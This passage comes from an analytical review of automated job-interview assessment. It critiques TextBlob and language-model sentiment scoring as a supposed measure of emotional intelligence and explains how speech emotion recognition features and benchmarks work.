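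Longer answers make the score more stable but not more valid. A candidate who spends ten minutes describing complaints will get a stable negative score, even though the interviewer chose the subject. Averaging can also hide what a listener would notice most. Guo and colleagues suspect that the lowest score from their language model worked best because one bad exchange, such as a refused request, lowered people's opinion of the whole conversation.

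### Agreeing with readers and detecting feelings

Most of these accuracy figures measure whether a tool agrees with people who read the text, not whether the text reveals what the speaker feels.

Language models score sentiment much more accurately than word lists do. In Li and colleagues' study, they agreed with individual experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Adding TextBlob to the panel as a sixth annotator lowered overall agreement (kappa) on the asthma posts from 0.59 to 0.45, while adding the best OpenAI model raised it to 0.61.

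Weitl-Harms and Hastings (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment*, found a similar gap in product feedback. Each respondent chose five adjectives to describe a product and could explain each choice. The language models' scores correlated at up to 0.97 with expert scores over 106 sets of responses. VADER's correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.78, depending on the product and on how the researchers combined each person's comments. Feedback built around adjectives should be easy for a word list to score, so VADER's inconsistency here suggests it would also be unreliable on harder text.

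Keeman also tested a small emotion classifier that reads context, and it struggled to name the emotion in stories without emotion words. It rated these stories as more likely to be emotional than matched neutral ones, but named the intended emotion only 5.2% of the time, below the 14.3% expected from guessing. On texts with emotion words, it was right 82.5% of the time. Larger models seem to depend less on emotion words. In earlier work on six language models, Keeman found that their internal activity separated emotional stories from neutral ones perfectly, and that telling the eight emotions apart became only 1–7% less accurate without those words.

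Newer models may do better still, but disagreement among human readers limits how high any tool can score on such tests. Hemmatian and colleagues cite agreement of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect, among trained annotators labeling sentiment on social media.

Even careful readers often misjudge which emotion a writer felt. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* that standard benchmarks almost always rely on labels from third parties rather than the people who felt the emotions. They analysed 1,001 descriptions of events, each by someone who had named the emotion they felt. Five readers per description saw the text with the emotion word removed and tried to pick the emotion from a list of seven. About a quarter of their answers were wrong, and the error rate was somewhat higher for descriptions by men.

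Some of those errors must be confusions between similar emotions, such as guilt and shame, and readers would probably do better at telling good feelings from bad. But the writers were trying to describe an emotion, while candidates often try to hide theirs. A language model that matched human readers perfectly would also make the same mistakes they do.

Words carry some information about feelings. In *The words of our inner worlds*, people reported their dreams and wandering thoughts and rated how they had felt. Scores from LIWC, a commercial word-list program, tracked those ratings both between people and across each person's reports. In *Digital Phenotyping of Voice Biomarkers for Psychological States in College Students*, students recorded themselves on their phones, and the transcripts were more positive on days they felt better.

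Language models can also detect such signals. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures* reports that people were more stressed on days when a language model found more negative emotion in their words. Stress was 0.68 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in negative emotion. Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and Luz (2026), in *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs*, report correlations of up to 0.8 between language models' estimates and people's scores on a well-being questionnaire. That figure covers only 80% of the data, and leaving out the worst-predicted cases can raise a correlation sharply. The questionnaire also measures well-being, which is more lasting than a mood.

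None of these studies tested job applicants, and there are good reasons to expect weaker results for applicants. Several of the links come mainly from comparing the same person on different days. A researcher with weeks of recordings can detect when someone who always talks gloomily sounds brighter than usual on a good day, but an employer usually has one recording and compares it with other people's. People who keep a diary for researchers also have little reason to hide a bad mood, while candidates have a strong reason to hide it.

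### What word lists are still good for

Word lists are easy to audit. With TextBlob's list of scored words, an employer could tell a rejected candidate that a low score came from "hard" and "angry". An employer could also ask a language model to explain its scores, as Weitl-Harms and Hastings did, but the explanation it generates may not describe how it arrived at them.

Word-list scores are also perfectly repeatable. When Weitl-Harms and Hastings ran GPT-4o three times on the same responses, the scores from different runs correlated at 0.90 to 0.92. TextBlob would have given identical scores each time. That helps an employer who has to reconstruct a decision later, but TextBlob also repeats its mistakes.

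The speed and low price of word-list scoring matter less than they once did. *Multimodal Sentiment and Emotion Analysis Framework for Personalized Health Coaching Messages* reports that VADER took less than a millisecond per message and was 69% accurate, while RoBERTa, an older and smaller kind of language model, took about ten milliseconds and was 88% accurate. The messages were synthetic, so the accuracy figures may not carry over to real ones. The difference in speed is negligible when a candidate takes two minutes to answer. Weitl-Harms and Hastings estimated that GPT-4o-mini could score a million short responses for $402. Even if an interview answer cost ten times as much, scoring a thousand of them would cost about $4.

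Word-list scores are most useful when averaged over many texts. For example, a company might want to know whether staff comments became gloomier after a reorganisation. With ten thousand comments, it doesn't need the right score for each one, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel out.

Averaging more texts doesn't cancel errors that go in the same direction. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* examined LIWC's list of positive words across 1,208 US counties. The use of positive words that also relate to work correlated at 0.33 with life satisfaction, but at 0.57 with income and education. A county could therefore look happier partly because more of its residents had well-paid jobs to tweet about. The company can limit this problem by asking the same staff the same question before and after the reorganisation, but a recruiter comparing two strangers from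 one interview each can't.

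## Whether a polarity score can measure emotional intelligence

Some developers treat a polarity score as evidence of how well a candidate handles emotions. Lal and Benkraouda (2024), in *Exploring the Implementation of AI in Early Onset Interviews*, describe an interview bot that runs TextBlob on the transcript. They write that the result can "showcase the emotional intelligence of the interviewee", but they never test this. Whether it could be true depends partly on what emotional intelligence is, which psychologists disagree about.

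### An ability or a set of traits

The psychologists Salovey and Mayer proposed emotional intelligence in 1990 as a kind of intelligence that some people have more of than others. The current version of their model, in *The ability model of emotional intelligence* (Mayer, Caruso and Salovey, 2016), describes it as the ability to reason soundly about emotions and to use them to think better. The model divides the problems people solve with this ability into four branches. The workplace examples in the table are invented.

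| Branch | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving emotions | Recognising feelings in faces, voices and words, and in oneself | Noticing that a rude customer is frightened |
| Using emotions | Matching tasks to moods, or calling up a feeling to relate to someone | Checking invoices on a gloomy afternoon |
| Understanding emotions | Knowing what causes feelings, how they mix and how they change | Expecting the customer's anger to fade once the part arrives |
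| Managing emotions | Keeping up, calming or strengthening feelings in oneself and others | Letting the customer finish before replying |

Under this model, a person can be emotionally intelligent without being cheerful. One skill in the managing branch is staying open to both pleasant and unpleasant feelings, because both carry information. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people often do detailed work better when they are sad than when they are happy.

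Other psychologists treat emotional intelligence as part of personality. According to the review *Emotional Intelligence Measures*, Petrides and Furnham define it in their trait model as a lasting pattern of behaviour. The model has fifteen dimensions in four groups: well-being, self-control, emotionality and sociability. Mixed models combine traits like these with competencies and abilities.

The journalist Daniel Goleman made emotional intelligence famous and claimed that it matters more for leadership than general intelligence. *Emotional Intelligence and Transformational Leadership* describes his explanation for this as conceptual, not empirical. Mayer, Salovey and Caruso (2008) objected in *Emotional intelligence* that some researchers were using the term for a mixture of happiness, self-esteem and optimism.

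A polarity score reflects how cheerful a candidate's words are, so it has some chance of measuring emotional intelligence if the definition includes well-being, but much less chance if the definition is based on solving problems.

### How psychologists test it

The best-known ability test is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, or MSCEIT. It has 141 items and takes 30 to 45 minutes, according to *Emotional intelligence and academic performance in first and final year medical students*. In one type of item, the test-taker looks at a photograph of a face and rates how strongly it shows each of several emotions. In another, the test-taker reads about a problem between people and judges how best to handle it.

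It is less obvious what makes an answer to such a question correct. The MSCEIT has had two scoring keys, one based on the answers of 5,000 ordinary people and the other on those of 21 experts. Critics can fairly object that a majority may be wrong about emotions. For the new edition, Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, argue for "veridical" scoring, which aims to mark answers by whether they are true and not by how many people chose them. (Mayer, Caruso and Salovey receive royalties from the MSCEIT.)

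Trait tests are questionnaires. In a common one, the short form of the Trait Emotional Intelligence Questionnaire, people rate how far they agree with 30 statements. Another, the Wong and Law scale, has 16 statements, such as "I have good control of my emotions". These tests are quick but rely on people knowing themselves. Mayer and colleagues say that people estimate their own emotional intelligence poorly, because they go by self-confidence, self-esteem and wishful thinking.

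The Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale is the most useful comparison with TextBlob because it also scores what people write in their own words. Lane and Smith (2021), in *Levels of Emotional Awareness*, describe it as a test of how well people can conceptualise and describe their own and other people's emotions. *Impaired emotional awareness is associated with childhood maltreatment exposure* reproduces one of its scenarios, in which you and your best friend compete for a prize at work and your friend wins. You then describe how each of you would feel. *How Is Emotional Awareness Related to Emotion Regulation Strategies* sets out the scoring. The answers below are invented.

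| Score | What the answer contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A bodily sensation, or not knowing | I'd feel tired. |
| 2 | An urge to act, or a general good or bad feeling | I'd feel bad. |
| 3 | A single emotion | I'd feel sad. |
| 4 | A mixture of emotions | I'd feel sad but proud of her. |
| 5 | A different mixture for each person | I'd feel sad but proud of her, and she'd feel happy but guilty. |

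Polarity only distinguishes good from bad, and an answer that does no more than that gets 2 out of 5. The best answers mix pleasant and unpleasant feelings, so their positive and negative words offset each other and move the TextBlob average towards zero.

A computer can score this test using a word list. *Development and validation of a computer program for measuring emotional awareness* tested a German program on 208 people. Its scores correlated at 0.97 with hand scoring, and people with higher scores were better at identifying emotions in faces. TextBlob also uses a word list, but it gives credit for pleasantness, whereas the German program gives credit for distinguishing emotions. The German program also has an easier task, because everyone responds to the same scenarios and has to describe the feelings of two people.

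However, emotional awareness is narrower than emotional intelligence. Lane and Smith point out that the scale measures how finely people distinguish emotions, not whether they attribute the right emotions to others. A candidate could get a high score with a detailed but mistaken account of a colleague's feelings.

### What it adds to a prediction of job performance

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, find a modest link between emotional intelligence and job performance. Doǧru (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Relationships Between Emotional Intelligence and Employee Outcomes*, combined 68 samples covering 23,269 employees. The correlations with performance were 0.28 for ability tests, 0.33 for self-report tests and 0.31 for mixed tests. An earlier meta-analysis, *The relation between emotional intelligence and job performance* (2010), found correlations of 0.24 to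 0.30.

These figures are corrected correlations, which estimate how strong the link would be if the measures had no error. Doǧru's uncorrected correlations range from 0.24 to 0.28. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation in performance.

Doǧru's figures are approximate. Some of the studies used employees' ratings of their own performance, and people who think highly of themselves may score well on both those ratings and a self-report test. The averages are also inconsistent. The uncorrected average is 0.21 for published samples and 0.30 for unpublished ones, which combine to about 0.23 when weighted by size, but the table gives 0.26 for all the samples together.

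The main dispute is over whether self-report and mixed tests measure anything new. *Why does self-reported emotional intelligence predict job performance?* (2015) looked only at performance as rated by supervisors, and put the correlation at 0.29, down from an earlier estimate of 0.47. The researchers then took account of seven other qualities:

- ability-based emotional intelligence
- general mental ability
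- conscientiousness
- emotional stability
- extraversion
- self-efficacy, which is a person's belief that they can succeed
- people's ratings of their own performance

The link with job performance disappeared (−0.02). Together, the seven correlated at 0.79 with the mixed tests and so account for about 62% of the variation in those scores. Mixed tests therefore seem to predict performance because they combine several things that psychologists could already measure.

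The 2010 meta-analysis had been more favourable, finding that self-report and mixed tests improved predictions even after controlling for cognitive ability and the Big Five. But it did not control for self-efficacy or self-rated performance, which may explain much of the disagreement. A weaker claim than Goleman's is still possible, that an employer could find a mixed test useful as a convenient bundle of measures.

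Ability tests overlap less with personality, but what their scores predict depends on the job. *Emotional Intelligence* (2010), another meta-analysis, found that higher scores predicted better performance in jobs with high emotional labour, where workers have to manage feelings as part of their work, and worse performance in jobs with little of it. An employer who selected for emotional intelligence in every job could therefore hire people who perform worse in some of them.

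*Are Effect Sizes in Emotional Intelligence Field Declining?* found smaller effects for ability tests than for mixed ones, and suggested that the ability model may be too narrow or its tests may not measure it well. Mayer and colleagues would expect modest effects, since people do not always use the abilities they have. But they acknowledge that test results do not show the four branches as separate abilities, that there is no strong evidence for a distinct ability to use emotions, and that emotional intelligence could be part of a broader ability to reason about people.

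### Two answers about a conflict

Suppose an automated interview asks for an example of a conflict at work. These two answers are invented.

**Answer A:** "My colleague was angry that I had changed the rota. I guessed that he was afraid for his evenings with his son. I was angry that he had shouted at me, and anxious about the deadline. I waited until the shift ended, told him that I should have asked, and we redrew the rota."

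**Answer B:** "We had a great team. Everyone was happy, and I was able to avoid conflict. I am an honest person and I am happy to help."

The scores below assume that TextBlob recognises only the words listed.

| Answer | Recognised words | Polarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | angry −0.5; afraid −0.6; angry −0.5; anxious −0.25 | −0.46 |
| B | great +0.8; happy +0.8; able +0.5; honest +0.6; happy +0.8 | +0.70 |

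Answer A gives evidence for three of the four branches. The candidate recognised two emotions in her colleague and two in herself, worked out why he was upset, and waited for a better moment to talk. On the emotional awareness scale, the answer would probably earn 5 points, because it describes a different mixture of feelings for each person. Answer B names one feeling, happiness, and attributes it to everyone. It would probably earn 3 points at most, but TextBlob rates its polarity more than one point higher than answer A's.

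The candidate who gave answer A might have invented the story or misread her colleague, and even a good account of a conflict is weaker evidence of emotional intelligence than a test with correct answers. But her answer still gives a human assessor some evidence, most of it in the verbs and the reasons, which TextBlob does not score.

Polarity sometimes gives a reasonable result. If a third candidate says "My manager was angry all day, and I hate him", the score is −0.65, and most interviewers would probably also mark the answer down. But answer A's score is much closer to this one than to answer B's. An employer who rejected everyone below zero would reject the perceptive candidate along with the bitter one.

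Small changes in wording would also raise answer A's score. If the candidate added "He was happy with it, and we had a great summer", the score would go from −0.46 to −0.04, even though the extra sentence describes a good outcome and adds almost nothing about her skill.

### How word tone compares with a questionnaire

Invented answers can show that a polarity score may not match a person's emotional intelligence, but not how often that happens. To find out, researchers have to test people's emotional intelligence and score the same people's words with a sentiment tool. The closest study is *Characteristics of online user-generated text predict the emotional intelligence of individuals* (Dover and Amichai-Hamburger, 2023), in which 606 Reddit users completed the Wong and Law questionnaire and shared their posts. The researchers then measured the posts with LIWC, the commercial word-list program.

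The table shows how the use of four kinds of words correlated with the questionnaire's four parts.

| Part of the questionnaire | Positive tone | Negative tone | Sadness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding own emotions | 0.08 | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Understanding others' emotions | 0.17 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Using emotions | 0.08 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Regulating emotions | 0.07 | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.02 |

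This is evidence for a link, mostly in the direction that would support using polarity. People who wrote more positively rated themselves as slightly more emotionally intelligent. LIWC's overall tone score, the nearest equivalent to polarity, correlated at 0.15 with understanding others' emotions, 0.14 with using emotions and 0.10 with regulating them. Its correlation with understanding one's own emotions was too weak to distinguish from chance.

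A correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2% of the variation. It is also possible to work out how often it would lead to the right choice between two people. If both scores follow a bell curve, the chance that the person with the more positive tone also has the higher questionnaire score is:

chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π = 0.5 + 0.151 / 3.142 ≈ 0.55

An employer who always chose the more positive of two writers would choose the person with the higher self-rating 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

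Negative words, which lowered candidates' TextBlob scores the most, had almost no relation to understanding other people's emotions (−0.05). They were most strongly linked to using emotions (−0.20), which the questionnaire measures partly with the statement "I am a self-motivated person". Someone in low spirits might well disagree with that statement and write gloomily without being any worse at reading or calming other people.

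Dover and Amichai-Hamburger are more hopeful, because they also combined many features of the text. Their combined models accounted for 9–16% of the variation in scores on the four parts of the questionnaire, which they compare to how well SAT scores predict college grades. But the models used 104 features, including articles and words about work, money and death, so we can't tell much from their accuracy about tone alone. The researchers also selected the features and measured the accuracy on the same 606 people. A model is usually less accurate on new people, because some of the patterns it found were there only by chance in the original sample.

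Interviews would probably weaken the link further. The median Reddit user in the study had written 8,375 words on subjects of their own choosing, whereas a candidate gives a few hundred words on subjects the employer chooses and tries to make a good impression. The study also relied on people's ratings of their own emotional skills, and the link between tone and scores on an ability test could be weaker.

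No published study seems to have compared TextBlob polarity scores or language models' ratings of interview answers with candidates' scores on the MSCEIT or a similar ability test. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) reports that Dalal and colleagues gave emotional intelligence tests to language models, but a model that passes such a test may still be bad at judging a candidate from a story.

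Other uses of TextBlob have the same gap. In a section on "personality assessment", *Lexicon-Based Sentiment Analysis on Text Polarities with Evaluation of Classification Models* (2024) applies TextBlob and VADER to about 3,000 tweets by a politician. It reports that most were positive, but does not compare the result with any measure of the politician's personality.

### Reliability, overlap and prediction

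The emotional awareness scale has a test-retest reliability of 0.79 over four weeks, according to *Prolonged Non-metabolic Heart Rate Variability Reduction as a Physiological Marker*. No such figure seems to exist for TextBlob polarity in interviews. The reliability of polarity scores is unlikely to be as high unless every candidate gets the same questions both times, because candidates use different words to describe a failure than to describe an achievement.

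Discriminant validity is doubtful too, because polarity could easily reflect a candidate's mood, general cheerfulness or choice of story. The MSCEIT keeps such tendencies apart from skill. *Emotional intelligence assessment in a graduate entry medical school curriculum* notes that the test reports positive–negative bias as a supplementary score.

A link with personality would not make polarity a good measure of emotional intelligence either. Mayer and colleagues cite correlations between ability-based emotional intelligence and the Big Five traits. The strongest is 0.25, for agreeableness, and the correlation with emotional stability is 0.17. Even if polarity measured agreeableness perfectly, it would account for only about 6% of the variation in emotional intelligence.

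The link with job performance would probably be weaker still. Suppose polarity correlates at 0.15 with emotional intelligence, as overall tone did with one part of the Reddit questionnaire, and emotional intelligence correlates at 0.3 with job performance. If polarity has no other connection with performance, we can multiply the two:

0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045

That would account for 0.2% of the variation in performance. Polarity might predict performance in some other way, for instance because cheerful people stay longer in sales jobs. An employer could test that directly, but a positive result would support calling the score a predictor of sales performance, not a measure of emotional intelligence.

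### Whether positive wording impresses interviewers

The best argument for using polarity to measure emotional intelligence is that choosing positive words may be a social skill. In the ability model, the branch for managing emotions includes influencing other people's emotions to get a desired result. A candidate who describes a bad week without lowering the interviewer's mood is arguably doing this, and might do the same with customers.

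*Automated Analysis and Prediction of Job Interview Performance* (Naim, Tanveer and colleagues, 2015) begins with an example that makes it plausible that a polarity score could measure emotional intelligence. Two students describe leading a robotics project. John says his team did "a wonderful job" and that it was a lot of fun. Matt calls it "a totally crazy experience" in which the students did almost nothing until the last moment, so he had to step in. Naim and colleagues expect most people to find John more enthusiastic and engaging. Matt seems to have faced the harder problem. He also hesitates and looks away, so the example does not isolate the effect of his words.

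Their data came from 138 mock interviews, two with each of 69 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Nine online workers rated each video on a scale of 1 to 7 for overall performance, whether they would recommend hiring the student, and 14 other qualities. The researchers measured the students' words, voices and faces, and trained a model to predict the ratings from a weighted sum of these features. They put all the features on the same scale, so the weights are roughly comparable.

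| Feature | Weight for overall rating | Weight for hiring recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Words per second | +0.104 | +0.138 |
| Smiling | +0.079 | +0.101 |
| Positive-emotion words | −0.073 | −0.077 |
| Filler words | −0.085 | −0.126 |

All else being equal, the model slightly lowered its prediction for students who used more positive-emotion words. Negative-emotion words were not among the twenty most heavily weighted features for either rating. Sadness words even had a small positive weight (+0.069) in the prediction of friendliness.

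In the article's text, however, the researchers write that both ratings rise with the proportion of positive words and fall with the proportion of negative ones, which they say agrees with their experience. The text and the weights could both be right. Students who use cheerful words may also smile more and speak more fluently. Cheerful words could then go with higher ratings overall and still have a negative weight in a model that also includes smiling and fluency. But the passage is supposed to explain the weights, so it may be a mistake.

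The study does not show that positive words harm candidates. With 138 videos and dozens of overlapping features, a small weight could easily change sign in another sample. The students came from one university, and the interviews were not for a particular job. The model's predictions correlated at about 0.70 with the ratings of overall performance, but that figure may be too high because the researchers split the videos at random, so they may have trained the model on one of a student's interviews and tested it on the other.

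Lal and Benkraouda's study gives the argument more support, though it was tiny. Two hiring managers read ten scripted interviews and rated those with a positive tone 3.84 out of 5 on average and those with a negative tone 2.20, so positive wording may well please some interviewers.

Pleasing an interviewer is only weak evidence of emotional intelligence. Some people sound positive because they are naturally cheerful, have had easy jobs, or are following a career adviser's advice. In an automated interview, there may also be no interviewer whose feelings the candidate has to manage. Once candidates learn that software is counting their positive words, using more of them shows only that they know how the scoring works.

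Lal and Benkraouda treat the managers' preference for a positive tone as a bias that AI should remove, but they also suggest that employers can learn about emotional intelligence from the same tone. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if tone reveals a skill that the workforce needs, the managers were right to take some notice of it.

### The experiment with ten scripted interviews

Lal and Benkraouda designed their bot to interview candidates for a web developer job. It transcribes each spoken reply, has ChatGPT write a response, and reads the response aloud. A separate function runs TextBlob on the stored conversation and labels it positive, negative or neutral. That conversation apparently includes the bot's side, so a "Great!" from the bot might raise the candidate's score.

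The experiment did not test whether a polarity score can measure emotional intelligence. In each of the ten interviews, the chatbot asked a simulated candidate to multiply 49 by 54. One of the researchers made up the replies, and an artificial voice spoke them. The replies showed one of five levels of knowledge, from 1 (no understanding) to 5 (a correct and confident answer), in either a positive or a negative tone. The chatbot rated each candidate from 1 to 5, and the two managers rated the transcripts.

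| Assigned knowledge | Positive tone: chatbot | Positive tone: managers | Negative tone: chatbot | Negative tone: managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| **Average** | **3.22** | **3.84** | **3.48** | **2.20** |

None of these results come from TextBlob. The "Sentiment Analysis" column in the original table lists the tones that the researchers had chosen for the scripts, and they report no polarity scores. No one took a test of emotional intelligence, and a multiplication problem gives a candidate little chance to show it.

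The paper's main result is that AI reduces "sentiment-driven biases" by 41.2%, but this figure is wrong. The managers rated the positive candidates 0.62 points higher than the chatbot did, and the negative ones 1.28 points lower. Lal and Benkraouda add these differences and get 2.06, but the correct sum is 1.90. The 41.2% seems to come from dividing 2.06 by 5, the highest possible rating. With the correct sum, the result would be 38%.

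Neither percentage measures a reduction in bias, which would require comparing how much tone affected each set of ratings. The managers rated positive candidates 1.64 points higher than negative ones, while the chatbot rated them 0.26 points lower. The chatbot's gap is therefore about 84% smaller than the managers' gap, and in the opposite direction. This figure is larger than 41.2%, but ten scripts are far too few to show that it would hold for real interviews.

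The chatbot's ratings were closer than the managers' to the assigned levels of knowledge, with an average error of 0.39 points compared with 0.82. The managers gave 3 points both to the cheerful candidate who understood nothing and to the negative one who solved the problem correctly and confidently. The chatbot avoided this error, which is serious if an employer wants to know who can multiply.

However, the comparison was not entirely fair to the managers. The chatbot received the definitions of the five levels, and the researchers wrote the replies to match those definitions. The researchers don't mention giving the managers the same definitions. If the managers were judging who would make a good colleague, they had some reason to consider tone, because the negative scripts were supposed to include harsh comments.

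So the part of the system that performed well was a language model with clear instructions to rate knowledge. Its success is, if anything, a reason to ignore tone when assessing knowledge, and it isn't evidence that TextBlob can assess emotional intelligence. Lal and Benkraouda acknowledge that they used only ten cases and that their results would apply less well to jobs that depend heavily on emotional skills. Employers would have the most reason to measure emotional intelligence in those jobs.

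A proper test of their claim would be fairly simple. The researchers would have real candidates answer the same interview questions and take an ability test such as the MSCEIT, then correlate the test results with TextBlob's scores. With ten candidates, the correlation would have to reach about 0.63 to be distinguishable from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15, they would need about 350 candidates.

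## Inferring emotion from the sound of the voice

TextBlob scores only a transcript, but other systems analyze the recording itself for signs of emotion. Engineers call this speech emotion recognition, and its methods range from a few measurements of pitch and loudness to large neural networks.

### What the acoustic features measure

When a person speaks, air from the lungs makes the vocal cords vibrate, and the throat, tongue and lips shape the resulting sound into vowels and consonants. Acoustic features describe the vibration, the shaping or the timing of the speech.

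| Feature | What it measures | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | How many times a second the vocal cords open and close, in hertz (Hz) | Sex, age, asking a question |
| Loudness | The energy of the sound wave, usually in decibels | Distance from the microphone |
| Speech rate | Words or syllables per second | Accent, rehearsal |
| Pauses | Number and length of silences | Thinking, a stammer, a poor connection |
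| Jitter | How much the length of one vibration differs from the next | A cold, smoking, age |
| Shimmer | How much the strength of one vibration differs from the next | The same |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio | Energy of the regular vibration compared with the noise around it | Hoarseness, a fan in the room |
| Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) | The overall shape of the sound's spectrum, in a dozen or so numbers | The vowel, the speaker's anatomy, the microphone |

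Jitter is the average difference in length between neighbouring vibrations, divided by their average length. If four vibrations last 5.0, 5.1, 4.9 and 5.0 milliseconds, the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Their average is 0.133, and dividing by 5.0 gives a jitter of 2.7%. Shimmer is the same calculation using the height of each wave instead of its length. The harmonics-to-noise ratio is 10 × log₁₀(regular energy / noise energy), so a voice with 99 parts regular energy to one part noise energy scores about 20 decibels.

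MFCCs take more steps. The software splits a short stretch of sound into its frequencies and adds up the energy in a series of bands. It spaces the bands on the mel scale, which imitates human hearing:

mel = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + frequency / 700)

On this scale, 200 and 400 Hz are 226 mels apart, while 4,000 and 4,200 Hz are only 47 mels apart, because people hear differences between low sounds more easily. The software then takes the logarithm of each band's energy and compresses the results into a few numbers that describe the shape of the spectrum. "Delta" MFCCs measure how fast those numbers change.

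Anger, fear and excitement all tend to make speech louder, faster and higher-pitched, while sadness tends to make it quieter, slower and lower-pitched. But no single feature is unique to one emotion, and every feature in the table also varies for reasons unrelated to emotion.

### From a sound wave to an emotion

A traditional recogniser first cuts the recording into short frames, because the voice changes from one speech sound to the next. *Leveraging Multimodal Behavioral Analytics for Automated Job Interview Performance Assessment and Feedback* (Agrawal, George and colleagues, 2020) used frames of 20 to 100 milliseconds and computed 40 numerical features for each. With 50-millisecond frames, a one-minute answer produces 1,200 frames and 48,000 numbers. The software summarises them, for instance as the average and spread of each feature, and passes the summary to a classifier trained on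 labelled clips.

In newer recognisers, a neural network learns its own features. WavLM and HuBERT, two networks trained on large amounts of speech without emotion labels, turn raw sound into long lists of numbers. Part of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, can do the same. Developers then train a small network to predict emotion from these numbers, using clips with emotion labels. The learned numbers usually work better than hand-picked features, but nobody can tell a candidate that a particular number stands for pitch or hesitation.

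The last layer gives every emotion on a fixed list a score s, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(emotion) = e^s / (sum of e^s over all the emotions)

Scores of 2 for neutral, 1 for sad and 0 for angry become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The probabilities always add up to 100%, so the software has to divide that total among the emotions on its list. If the list doesn't include "nervous" or "concentrating", the software may label a nervous candidate as afraid, sad or neutral.

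Other recognisers rate the voice on continuous scales. Valence runs from negative to positive, and arousal from calm to active. Rage and delight are both high in arousal but are at opposite ends of the valence scale. Many systems add dominance, which runs from weak to strong.

Many of the best emotion recognisers use the speaker's words as well as the sound of the voice. In *MEDUSA*, Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2025) combined 14 models, most of which pair features of the sound with features of an automatic transcript. They trained on all the listeners' votes, so if two listeners chose "happy" and one chose "neutral", the target was two-thirds happy and one-third neutral. Training on only the winning label lowered accuracy by about two percentage points on average in the four models they checked.

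### The recordings behind the labels

A recogniser can learn only the link between voices and labels in its training recordings. Three collections of English speech recur in this research.

| Collection | Who speaks | Acted or natural | Who labels the emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP (2008) | 10 actors, in pairs, for about 12 hours | Acted, both scripted and improvised | Six annotators; the actors also rated some of their own clips |
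| MELD (2019) | The cast of the sitcom *Friends*, in about 13,700 lines | Acted for television | Other people who judged the clips |
| MSP-Podcast (final version 2025) | More than 3,600 podcast speakers, for 409 hours | Natural | At least five listeners per clip |

*VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) classifies MELD as "in-the-wild" recordings, while *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) lists it as acted. The "acted" label seems more useful to an employer, since MELD's sitcom actors exaggerate so that the audience can follow the joke. Of the 35 collections in the *VoxEmo* benchmark, 28 are acted.

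MSP-Podcast is closer to an interview, although podcasters are speaking for an audience. Busso and colleagues spent ten years on it. They cut podcasts into clips of 2.75 to 11 seconds and used more than 48 automatic criteria to find clips likely to be emotional. Listeners chose one of eight main labels (anger, sadness, happiness, surprise, fear, disgust, contempt or neutral) or supplied their own. At first the listeners were online workers, but some gave random answers, such as "happy" for every clip in a batch. The researchers then hired and trained students, and 75 student workers produced about two-thirds of the final labels.

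Even trained listeners often disagreed about a clip's main emotion. Their kappa was 0.41, and 18% of the clips had no winning label. For one test set, Busso and colleagues labelled every usable clip from 117 podcasts instead of selecting emotional ones. Nearly half of these clips were neutral, and kappa fell to 0.29. A composed candidate describing a past project probably sounds more like these clips than like the ones chosen for their emotion.

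### Accuracy on natural speech

Researchers usually report macro-F1. For each emotion, precision is the share of the software's labels that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. F1 combines them, and macro-F1 is the plain average over all the emotions, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A 2025 competition tested emotion recognisers on podcast clips. The organisers' summary, *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*, reports 93 research teams. The test had 3,200 clips. According to *MATER* (2025), one of the entries, they were balanced over eight emotions, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues won with a macro-F1 of 0.432 and an accuracy of 43.2%. Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) beat more than 95% of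 the submissions with a single model that scored just over 0.4.

The winning accuracy is about three and a half times the chance level, but most of the winning system's labels were still wrong. Corrected for chance, its agreement with the reference labels is a kappa of 0.35, compared with 0.51 between individual listeners on the released version of the balanced test set. However, the software had to match a majority vote, which is usually easier than matching one other person.

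The following results are all for classifying MSP-Podcast clips into eight emotions. Chance is about 0.125 on the balanced set and somewhat lower on the others. *Audio System One Model* (Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) reports the last four results, all on the same 3,113 clips.

| System | Test clips | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM, trained by Busso and colleagues | Balanced over emotions | 0.356 |
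| The same | Mostly chosen for emotion | 0.297 |
| The same | Not chosen for emotion | 0.206 |
| WavLM, trained by Bellver-Soler and colleagues | Development set | 0.333 |
| DeepSER, the building block of the winning entry | Development set | 0.400 |
| Bellver-Soler and colleagues' own model, sound only | Development set | 0.383 |
| Best of six general audio language models | Development set | 0.311 |

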